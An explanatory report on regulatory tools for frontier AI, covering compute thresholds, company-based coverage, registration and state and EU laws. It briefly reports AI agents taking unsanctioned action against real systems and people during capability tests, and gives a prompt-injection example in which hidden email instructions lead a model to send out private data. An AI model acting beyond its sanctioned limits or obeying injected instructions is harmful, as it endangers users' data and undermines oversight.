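# The design of regulatory tools for frontier AI

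## What regulatory tools for frontier AI are and who designs them

Regulatory tools for frontier AI are the legal duties and powers that governments use, or could use, to limit the dangers of the most capable AI models. A frontier AI model is a highly capable general-purpose model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as the ability to break into well-defended computer networks or help an amateur make a biological weapon. The definition covers models that could be dangerous because several of the tools apply before anyone knows whether a particular model is. The developer is the company or body that trains the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

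Similar tools have applied to banks, airlines and drug makers for decades. Adapting them to AI is newer, and much of that work comes from researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) and Google DeepMind, who often write together. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper, was an early statement of the agenda. Its lead authors included people from all three organisations and from OpenAI.

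### From training to release

Every tool acts at some stage of a model's life cycle, and the stages differ in how much an outsider can see.

A developer first trains a neural network on a very large amount of text, computer code and often images. The network predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training software compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to make the next prediction slightly better. Training on trillions of tokens takes many thousands of specialised chips and several months. The total number of arithmetic operations is the training compute, which engineers write as a power of ten, such as 10^26. A project of that size is hard to hide from the companies that sell chips and rent out data centres, so training is a government's earliest chance to learn about a model. Developers also commonly save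 a copy of the model partway through training, called a checkpoint, and Anderljung and colleagues suggest that rules could require tests on it before training ends.

The raw model is good at continuing text and not much else. The developer trains it further on example answers, ratings of its output, and tasks with checkable results, such as programming problems. This teaches the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, are concentrated around this stage. It matters which version the testers get, because a model that declines to discuss a pathogen may still contain information about it.

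The developer then uses the model internally, out of public view. Staff work with the model while contractors probe it, so the line between development and deployment is unclear. A thief can copy the weights at this stage, and some models are never released. Testing can also cause harm. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that two developers and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, disclosed in July 2026 that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs.

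Developers release models in two main ways. Many keep the weights on their own servers and give people access through an app or an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Others publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. A developer can patch or withdraw a model on its own servers but cannot recall downloaded copies.

A frontier model's capabilities keep changing after it is deployed. Customers train it further on their own data, users find prompts that get better results, and programmers connect it to search engines and other software. These changes can make a risk assessment out of date even if the developer doesn't change the model, so Anderljung and colleagues propose repeating a light version of the assessment regularly, for example every three months.

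### The five parts of a tool

A regulatory tool is a legal duty or power with five parts: whom it binds, what triggers it, what the bound party must do, who receives the result, and what happens after a breach.

American securities law is a familiar example. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires publicly traded companies to report specified financial information to the Securities and Exchange Commission after the end of each quarter and each year. A company that breaks the rules risks penalties, up to the loss of the registration that lets its stock trade.

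Changing one part can produce a different tool. Periodic reporting becomes incident reporting if an accident, rather than a calendar date, triggers the report. Reporting becomes licensing if the company may not act until the regulator approves its filing. Regulators' powers also fit this scheme. An inspection power obliges a developer to open its records, and the regulator's decision to inspect is the trigger. A developer's voluntary promise usually lacks the fifth part, because the developer faces no legal penalty for dropping the promise.

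Schwab and colleagues reviewed each provision in the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the European Union. Sixteen had provisions on at least three of the study's four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally required developers to evaluate their models, and almost every evaluation body lacked the power to act on its findings. The sample excludes the United States and China, where most frontier models come from, so it doesn't show what rules the main developers face at home.

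### Three problems that set frontier models apart

Much AI regulation applies to how AI is used, so an AI system in policing or in a power station has to meet the rules of that sector. Anderljung and colleagues think such rules are valuable but would not cover some of the most severe risks, and they give three reasons for regulating the model itself.

Their "unexpected capabilities problem" is that dangerous abilities can appear without anyone predicting or noticing them. A model's overall prediction error tends to fall smoothly as training compute grows, but some skills have seemed to appear suddenly, such as modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Some researchers doubt that these jumps are real. The argument largely holds even if they are right, because nobody can test a general-purpose model on every task, and users keep finding abilities that the developer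 missed. Experts also misjudge how fast capabilities advance. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes a study that asked specialists and forecasters how language models might affect epidemic risk. Models had already crossed capability thresholds that the experts had not expected until after 2030.

The "deployment safety problem" is the difficulty of controlling a model after its release. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find wordings that get around the refusals. Attackers can also hide instructions in ordinary documents. For example, a model that manages someone's email may read a message with a hidden instruction to send out private data, and follow it. Better training can only partly solve the problem, because the same output can be harmless or harmful depending on who wants it. Persuasive text, for instance, can be used in a company newsletter or a propaganda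 campaign.

Another difficulty is the "proliferation problem", the spread of models beyond their developers. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running a finished one cost far less, so many more people can misuse a model than can build it. Meta gave researchers restricted access to the weights of its LLaMa model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. Copying by imitation is slower. An outside group took about two years to reproduce and publish the equivalent of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that their examples may not be typical, and some of the copying was clearly beneficial.

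The problems make one another worse. A developer cannot guard against an ability it has not found, and if the weights are already public when someone finds it, no later safeguard will reach every copy. This is the main argument for acting before release. In 2023 the argument concerned future models, since the authors did not think that any deployed model yet posed severe risks of the kind they had defined. Three years later, Schwab and colleagues described models that give meaningful help towards biological and chemical weapons and can attack computer systems.

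The policy writer Anton Leicht, whose position Schwab and colleagues describe, argues that states without a frontier developer have little influence over how models are built and should focus instead on how people deploy them. His objection concerns those states' leverage and does not resolve the three problems. Focusing on deployment also has a drawback, because prohibitions on what a person does with a system can be enforced only after harm occurs. In the twenty jurisdictions, such prohibitions were nearly four times as common as prohibitions on what the system can do.

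### Standards, visibility and compliance

Anderljung and colleagues propose three building blocks for addressing the three problems. One is a process for writing safety standards that involves independent experts, academics and consumer representatives as well as companies. They also suggest an initial set of standards, under which developers would assess each model for dangerous capabilities and for how reliably they can control it, bring in outside experts to check it, use the assessed risk to decide whether and how to release it, and keep monitoring it after release. Evaluations, safety frameworks (a developer's published rules for handling risk) and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use) fill in the details of such standards.

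Regulatory visibility is how much a regulator knows about who AI developers are, what they are building and what the risks might be. Registration, safety reporting, incident reporting, audits and legal protection for whistleblowers all improve it. Visibility also creates a security risk, because a government file on the most advanced models would interest spies and thieves. One proposal is for regulators to collect only clearly necessary information and show it to few people.

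Compliance tools are meant to make developers follow the standards. They range from voluntary certification to fines by a supervisory authority to licensing, which is proposed only for the riskiest activities.

Writing a good standard requires knowing what developers do, and a regulator cannot sensibly punish departures from a standard until it has been written. Anderljung and colleagues therefore say that governments could start on standards and visibility immediately, but warn that rushed rules may lock in immature tests. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Paper launch*, a post by a co-author, puts visibility first and says that developers should tell the government about the compute behind a model and the capability evaluations they have run on it.

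The scheme rests partly on the paper's stated assumption that highly capable models will continue to need large resources. A regulator can keep track of a handful of developers. If millions of people could train a dangerous model, most of these tools would no longer have a small group of developers to target. According to the paper, effort might then have to shift towards regulating use and defending against attacks.

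The white paper by Anderljung and colleagues is closer to a list of options than to a joint programme. It has 24 authors, and a note on its publication page says that neither they nor their employers necessarily endorse every claim. They disagreed even on the definition of frontier AI. Some wanted to define it by the attempt to advance general capabilities, without first judging whether the result would be dangerous.

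### The three organisations and their methods

GovAI began about ten years ago and is now a US non-profit with a British subsidiary. It spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost double the year before, and ended that year with 40 full-time staff. Its annual report lists three institutional funders: Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy. According to an older policy page, *Conflict of Interest*, GovAI accepts no donations from for-profit organisations.

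CLTR is a British non-profit think tank. It works on AI risk, biological risk and government risk management, and particularly on advising the UK government, according to *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, its profile on Idealist, a site for non-profits. One of its larger grants is £4 million over three years from Open Philanthropy, which also supports GovAI. Open Philanthropy also promised to match up to £3 million of other donations, according to its grant page, *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience General Support*. Both think tanks are thus financially independent of AI companies and rely on the same philanthropy.

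Google DeepMind is the AI laboratory of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which funds it. It develops the Gemini models, so every regulatory tool for frontier developers would bind it. Its policy researchers work alongside the people who train and test those models, and can see work that think tanks could see only with the company's permission.

Much of the research relies on analogies. Anderljung and colleagues point to experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before anyone may test them in the United States, to show that governments sometimes regulate development as well as sale. The analogy is good evidence that such a requirement is legally workable, but weaker evidence that it would be effective for AI, because aviation has long-settled tests of airworthiness and aircraft, unlike AI models, can't be copied over the internet.

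Researchers also study existing practice case by case and survey experts. One GovAI project examined company policies that let a developer weaken its safeguards after a competitor releases a similar model. In a survey of 51 experts that the white paper cites, 98 percent agreed that laboratories should assess risks before deployment, but legislators still have to decide who does the assessments and what happens if they do them badly.

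Quantitative modelling is rarer and more ambitious. In a GovAI report summarised in the organisation's annual report, Luca Righetti tries to convert the results of biology tests into an estimate of risk. The scenario assumes that AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science graduates able to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. Righetti estimates that the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would then rise from 0.15 percent to 1.0 percent, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. These figures imply roughly 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so the estimated death toll depends heavily on the assumed severity of an epidemic. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the work and reached similar median estimates, all with high uncertainty.

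Some of the work goes directly into legal texts. Markus Anderljung, GovAI's director of policy and research, helped draft the EU's Code of Practice as a vice-chair. The code explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. CLTR works more closely with the British state, and in September 2025 it published a report on the UK's preparedness for AI-related security incidents (Whittaker, *Preparing for AI Emergencies*).

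### Company staff as authors of the rules

Three of the white paper's six lead authors worked for OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and eight of the 24 authors listed an affiliation with a company that builds AI models or with its research arm. GovAI's founder, Allan Dafoe, moved to a senior post at DeepMind and for a time also chaired GovAI's advisory board, but he is no longer on it. Jade Leung, a lead author from OpenAI, later became the British Prime Minister's AI adviser and chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute. GovAI gives companies feedback on their safety frameworks and also advises policymakers trying to understand those frameworks.

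The worry is regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the industry they are meant to restrain. This can happen without bad faith, because company authors may find the duties their employer already meets more reasonable than the ones it doesn't. The white paper calls for fines and outside scrutiny that would apply to its authors' own employers, but this does not rule out capture, since even strict rules can suit a large company if smaller rivals cannot afford to comply.

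The knowledge needed to regulate frontier AI sits inside the companies. A regulator that cannot tell a thorough evaluation from a superficial one is easy to capture, because it has to take the developer's word. According to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience post, industry has relevant expertise but also "a clear conflict of interest" over the details. The post recommends building institutions that can limit private influence, and seeking detailed input from academics and civil society before adopting a regime. Anderljung and colleagues also suggest waiting periods before regulators may take industry jobs, and rotation of roles within the agency. GovAI has a policy asking staff to withdraw from decisions in which they have a moderate or strong conflict of interest.

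AI companies' knowledge of their own models is a good reason to make them explain how the models work and what their tests found, but it does not follow that their employees should choose the thresholds or penalties. Those are the parts of a regulatory tool where an employer's interest is strongest.

### Laws and bills

The US federal government issued an executive order on AI in 2023 and later revoked it. The EU and several American states have since passed laws. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) gives the dates when the California and New York laws take effect, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, covers the Illinois statute. Congress was still considering three main proposals in early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

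| Law or bill | Date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 2024 | In force; duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
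| US federal proposals (FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act, SAFE AI Act) | 2026 | None is law; the SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft |

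## Deciding which models and companies are covered

A coverage threshold is the test in a law that decides which models or companies its duties apply to. Lawmakers can base it on compute, capability or the company. A compute threshold covers every model whose training took more than a stated number of operations. A capability threshold covers models that can do a particular thing, such as break into a well-defended network, so someone has to test a model to find out whether the law applies. A company-based threshold depends on the developer's revenue, research spending or size, regardless of its individual models.

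Tests that track the actual danger more closely are harder to apply. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), capability is a better proxy for risk than compute and is easier to evaluate than risk itself. Compute is the easiest to measure, and most of the first laws used it.

### Counting training compute

Engineers estimate the training compute of a language model with a rule of thumb:

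training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the network's adjustable weights. Processing one training token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards takes about four more. A model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or 9.6 × 10^25, operations. This is just under the 10^26 threshold in the California and New York laws, and training on two trillion more tokens would put the model over it.

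An outsider who does not know a model's design can estimate its training compute from the hardware. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a GovAI paper, gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, ten thousand A100s would need about a year to reach 10^26 operations.

Neither method settles which work counts as training. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first run on text, because research on how models improve with scale describes that run, fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent to its computation, and developers would otherwise have to recount every modified version. A recital in the EU AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

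*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) cites industry estimates that training after the first run had grown to between 10 and 20 percent of total training compute, which makes it more important than it seemed in 2024. The 400-billion-parameter model stays under 10^26 operations if later training adds 1 percent, but goes over if it adds 10 percent.

Ball and Ramakrishnan list more questions a statute would have to answer, such as whether to count operations lost when a run crashes and restarts from a checkpoint, and how to count training that continues after a model's release. A developer near the threshold has a reason to pick the answers that keep it below, and two states may pick different ones. Counting rules can also have bad side effects, which *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) tries to avoid. If safety training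 counts towards the total, a developer just below the threshold can stay there by doing less of it.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler start from the premise that a regulator cannot study every model, so it needs an easy way to pick out the few worth studying early enough to influence their training and release.

Large training runs are so expensive that developers plan them in detail. They can therefore estimate compute, the number of operations a run will use, before it starts, whereas capability tests have to wait until there is a model to test.

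Training compute is easy to measure. A developer can calculate it from the model's design with little effort, and a cloud company can check it from chip use without learning how the model works. Good capability tests take a lot of skilled labour, and even with them it is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability.

A developer that uses less compute to stay under the threshold gets a weaker model if its methods stay the same, so it gives up some of the capability that made the model worrying. It would lose much less by lowering its score on a particular test, since it may be able to choose the test.

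A high threshold also spares small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate, using optimistic assumptions about 2024 prices, that computing costs are about $70 million for a training run of 10^26 operations and $7 million for one of 10^25, excluding staff and experiments. This protection weakens over time because the compute a dollar buys has doubled about every two years.

The most disputable premise of compute thresholds is that compute tracks risk. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to make the model more capable, and more capable models tend to be riskier, but all three relationships are loose. Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy" and argue that crossing a threshold should, by itself, only oblige a developer to notify the government and examine the model. The results should then determine the safeguards, and the developer should be able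 to drop early precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. Similarly, in American environmental regulation, a contaminant above a set concentration triggers a full risk assessment.

The case for compute thresholds requires only that compute be a better measure of danger than anything else available before training. A few weak models above the threshold, or strong ones below it, do not refute that. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes a related point about registration, where wrongly including a harmless model costs very little. The defence of compute thresholds is much weaker when they trigger expensive duties.

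### Hooker's objections to a fixed number

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed compute threshold to work. Small models keep overtaking large ones. Over about two years, the best scores on a public leaderboard for models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 percent. Llama-3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters.

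Training compute depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the model, though. Meta trained the small Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. By the rule of thumb, Falcon took about five times as much compute, although it is about twenty-two times larger. The example still supports Hooker's argument, but less strongly.

A second objection is that training compute doesn't count improvements made after training. A model can give better results by writing out a long chain of reasoning, or by producing many answers and keeping the best. Hooker cites estimates that such techniques improve results as much as using 5 to 20 times the original compute. The kind of training data also matters. The 2023 US executive order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. One model exceeded this threshold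 sixfold without seeming any more dangerous than its predecessors, and a developer could avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the total.

Hooker also points out that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26. Heim and Koessler explain the numbers by their position relative to the leading models of mid-2024, which lay between the two. The EU's threshold of 10^25 therefore covered those models, while the American threshold of 10^26 was just above them. Neither number marked a known level of danger, so both needed revision as soon as the frontier moved.

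Heim and Koessler had expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually. In September 2024, a few months after their paper, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Pre-training has kept improving, although Caputo (2025) saw increasing evidence that progress from scaling it up was ending. The improvement comes increasingly from better methods, which a compute threshold cannot measure.

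### How fast a compute threshold ages

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate how quickly methods improve. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, and then fitted a simple equation:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain from extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. The average k was 0.168 across three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a fixed capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

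If the computation needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations now will take about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. That requirement falls below the EU's threshold of 10^25 after about fifteen months.

The estimate is rough. Ho and colleagues' results range from no reduction to a fiftyfold reduction per year, depending on the Llama family. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a narrower range of two to six times. Ho and colleagues also assume that efficiency improves equally fast at every scale, but Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large runs much more than small ones. A developer working with 10^24 operations may therefore get less than the full sixfold gain, so the two-year figure may be too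 low. It may instead be too high because the estimate leaves out distilled models, one of the cheapest routes to a capable small model.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Outside estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) reports a clarification that the figure includes the later stages of training. A commenter there adds that the largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

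So a duty that applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations misses some of the models it was meant to cover. These models are stronger evidence against the threshold than any of the 2024 examples, because they are a leading developer's own frontier models.

The same threshold can also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that by the end of 2028 there will be 165 models above 10^25 operations and 81 above 10^26. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that the second figure may be too high. Still, as chips get cheaper, more companies will train large models well behind the frontier.

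Heim and Koessler acknowledge that lowering the compute threshold to keep up with capability would bring in start-ups and universities, while raising it to keep the list short would leave out capable, efficient models. One alternative is a threshold that adjusts automatically, such as a tenth of the compute used to train the largest known model. Hooker prefers to rank each year's models on an index of several measures and scrutinise the top 5 to 10 percent. This would ensure that the regulator always had models to examine, but developers would lose one of the main advantages of a compute threshold, which is knowing before training whether a model will be covered.

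Pre-training loss, the error a model makes when predicting text, is a measure between compute and capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on it. Unlike compute, loss reflects improvements in methods, but it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Kaplan also sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

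### Covering the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on a developer's spending rather than on its models. Their sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The amount is only an illustration. The companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models, and legislators without technical training can understand a spending figure.

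One argument for regulating AI companies, and not only their models, compares banks with drug makers. American law regulates drugs largely product by product, which makes sense because a finished pill rarely becomes more dangerous because of something the manufacturer does later. A bank's product can suddenly become dangerous if the bank's controls fail, so much financial regulation applies to the institution. A widely used AI system is more like the bank's product, since its safety depends on continuous monitoring and on defences against new attacks.

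Some dangers don't come from any single model. A spy may steal a valuable training method, an employee may sabotage the security systems, or dozens of small models may work together on a task that none could do alone. Rules for companies can address these dangers directly. They also avoid the question of when an altered model becomes a new one, because the developer can report regularly on everything it is training or running.

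Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that capability thresholds give companies a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring them under the law. This is a good argument against using capability to decide who must test, but it is weaker when the law already covers the developer and requires the tests.

The obvious way to evade a spending threshold is to split the spending among subsidiaries. Banking law already deals with this by treating companies under common control as one, and there are so few frontier developers that such splitting would be easy to spot.

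Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more about small companies. If dangerous capabilities spread to cheap models, a threshold of $1 billion will miss many of the people who can build them, and they admit they have no very good answer. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, a run that costs $70 million today could be matched for about $2 million in two years, even if chips get no cheaper. Company-based rules would then still cover the first developers to reach each new dangerous capability, but not those that reach it later.

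Revenue and spending tests can also cover different companies. A spending test would cover a new laboratory with billions from investors and nothing to sell, but a revenue test would exclude it even if its models led the field.

### The triggers in law

The laws and bills so far combine these ideas in different ways.

| Law or bill | Test for the model | Test for the company |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | None |
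| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute | None |
| EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 operations; other routes based on capability or reach | None |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Further duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million in annual revenue for the main duties |

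The EU uses compute as a proxy for capability. Its strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which include any model at least as capable as the most advanced ones. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is this capable, and its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer can then argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its training data, benchmark results and number of users.

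California's law defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a large frontier developer and has to do more, including publishing a safety framework. This approach is close to a hybrid that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe, in which one large model brings the whole company under the law.

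SB 53's duties to publish a framework and to report on new releases apply only to "frontier models", meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company may therefore be subject to SB 53 because of one very large model while its smaller models remain outside those duties, even if some are more capable than last year's largest.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act with amendments that brought it closer to California's law (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). Illinois followed with SB 315, whose audit requirement applies to large frontier developers. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, thinks the three states coordinated their laws. Shared definitions prevent a developer from being covered in one state but not another. They also mean that if a threshold is out of date in California, it is out of date in New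 York too.

The Commission can change the EU's threshold through a delegated act, without a new law. In California, only the legislature can change the threshold, but the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027.

### Three hard cases

In distillation, a developer uses the answers of a large "teacher" model to train a smaller "student". Training a student with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations. If a teacher with 400 billion parameters generates one trillion of those tokens, that takes about 8 × 10^23 more. Even under the EU's broad way of counting, the total is 2.6 × 10^24, about a quarter of the threshold.

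*Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, by the law firm Fenwick, points out that the EU could still cover a distilled model based on its capabilities, because the AI Act allows classification by benchmarks and other technical tools. Someone would first have to notice the model and test it. California's law has no equivalent provision. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, before the amendments, expressly covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million. A company-based threshold covers a model that a large developer distils from its own flagship, but not one that a small rival trains on answers bought through the flagship's API.

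When one company heavily modifies another's open model, coverage can depend on whose compute counts. Suppose one company publishes the weights of a model that took 8 × 10^25 operations to train, and a second company adds 3 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. Under European Commission guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties if it uses more than a third of the original compute. The second company used 37.5 percent, so the EU would cover it. The finished model exceeds California's threshold of 10^26 operations, but the state's law defines a frontier developer by the compute that the developer itself has used or intends to use. Neither company used 10^26, so the law seems to cover neither.

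Most modifications to existing models are small. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), and that can be enough to remove a model's refusals. No workable compute threshold would cover everyone who does this. Heim and Koessler's approach instead relies on the original developer, whose evaluations should include fine-tuning the model to bring out its full capabilities. This works only if the developer runs the evaluations before making the weights public.

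The remaining case is a model that its developer never releases. Anthropic's published data include three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, and the last scored well above the company's best released model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. The EU AI Act mainly covers models that a provider places on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used only for research and development before release, so a model that its developer never means to sell may escape, even if the company uses it for much of its research. California's definition depends on training, not release, so it covers an internal model above 10^26 operations from the start of the training run. It does not cover a model below that threshold, however capable. Under a spending threshold, neither release nor training compute would matter,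 because the developer spends the same money whether or not it releases the model.

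## Registration, advance notice of training and checks by cloud providers

A government can't regulate a frontier developer without knowing that the developer exists and what it is training. Company registration requires a developer to tell the government who it is, who owns it and whom officials can contact. Model registration adds an entry for each model above a threshold, usually before release. Advance notice of training requires the developer to tell the government about a large training run before starting it, when the developer can describe its plans but there is no model to test yet.

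Unlike licensing, these duties let a developer go ahead once it has filed. An official alarmed by a filing can ask questions, alert other agencies or use powers under another law, but cannot refuse the filing. A developer that submits a complete and honest description of a dangerous model has met its duty under a registration law and can release the model the same day.

### From public monitoring to a register

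Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, argued that AI kept surprising governments because officials had no steady source of information about it, and convening experts from time to time was too slow. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to measure progress continuously, using benchmarks, research papers and tests of products on sale. One pilot project they suggested would track who controls the main inputs to AI, including computing power, so that policymakers would know whom they might need to regulate.

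Under the 2021 proposal, governments would examine what any customer could buy, without a register or privileged access to company secrets. That was reasonable at the time, when readers could often estimate the compute behind a model from the paper describing it. It works less well now. Kaplan disclosed that outsiders had typically overestimated the compute behind Claude models, which suggests that public estimates have become unreliable. Customers also cannot test models that developers use only internally.

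Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) proposed compulsory disclosure in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Developers of models slightly above GPT-4's level would have to describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure government office. The office would keep the descriptions confidential and would not receive the weights or the training data.

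The proposal would make it illegal to use an unregistered model as well as to release one, so business customers would ask for proof of registration before buying. A developer that filed misleading information could lose its registration, and nobody could then lawfully use its model. This penalty makes the scheme closer to licensing than it first appears. Whether it is still registration depends on the grounds on which the office can deregister a model. If it can do so only for false or missing information, it has no power over a dangerous model whose developer describes it honestly.

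Hadfield also co-wrote a much fuller design, *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), which specifies what a registry entry would contain. The table lists the main items and one way a regulator could use each.

| Part of the entry | What a regulator could do with it |
|---|---|
| Developer's identity and contacts | Serve legal papers, or reach someone in an emergency |
| Parameters, training compute, and the amount, type and source of data | Work out which rules apply, and forecast the next generation |
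| Outline of the model's design and the hardware behind it | Compare the entry with records from cloud companies |
| Whether the weights are public | Know whether the developer can still withdraw the model |
| Security measures | Find valuable models with weak protection |
| Results of the developer's own evaluations | Decide which models need a closer look |
| Functions, and monitoring after release | Connect a reported incident to a model |

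Developers would register a model before deployment and confirm or correct the entry twice a year. They could group similar models into families and keep full entries only for the most capable members. Developers would already have most of the information. A developer that failed to register would pay a percentage of its annual turnover as a fine.

McKernon and colleagues keep safety standards out of the register because they considered the available tests too immature to enforce. They also deny that the register is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation. Yet they list licences, compulsory audits and off-switches among the rules a register could support, so a developer has some reason to see it as a first step towards them.

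Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (published online in July 2025), explicitly sets out such a progression. Companies would first notify the government of planned frontier training runs. As the risks grew, they would also have to submit a risk assessment before each run, covering the model's expected capabilities, its security and the plans for testing it. The duty would become a licence only at the last stage, when a regulator might have to approve each run, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments.

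Belfield assumes that progress at the frontier will continue to depend on ever larger training runs, and acknowledges that the case for the scheme would be much weaker if it didn't. Anthropic has frontier models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, which already casts doubt on that assumption.

### Registration and notice in law

Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the compute threshold or of learning that it will. Developers usually know before training starts that a model will meet the threshold, so the duty can work as advance notice. The Commission cannot refuse a notification, but the act's stricter duties come with it. A separate EU register covers high-risk uses of AI, such as in policing and education. McKernon and colleagues describe it as mainly a contact directory.

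New York registers companies under the RAISE Act, the final version of which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026. The act gives rule-making power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The state had opened registration by November, The Paypers reported.

The filing mostly covers ownership. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a copy of the statute, a large frontier developer must give the address of its headquarters and of each office in the state. If it or its ultimate parent is privately held, it must also name everyone who has a stake of 5 percent or more or has had one in the previous five years. For a publicly traded parent, the cut-off is 50 percent. The text on the New York State Senate website also requires three contacts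 for official inquiries and divides the cost of running the scheme among the developers. It makes it a breach to develop, deploy or operate a large frontier model in the state without a current filing. These details help an investigator who needs documents from a developer, but they do not provide advance notice of a new model.

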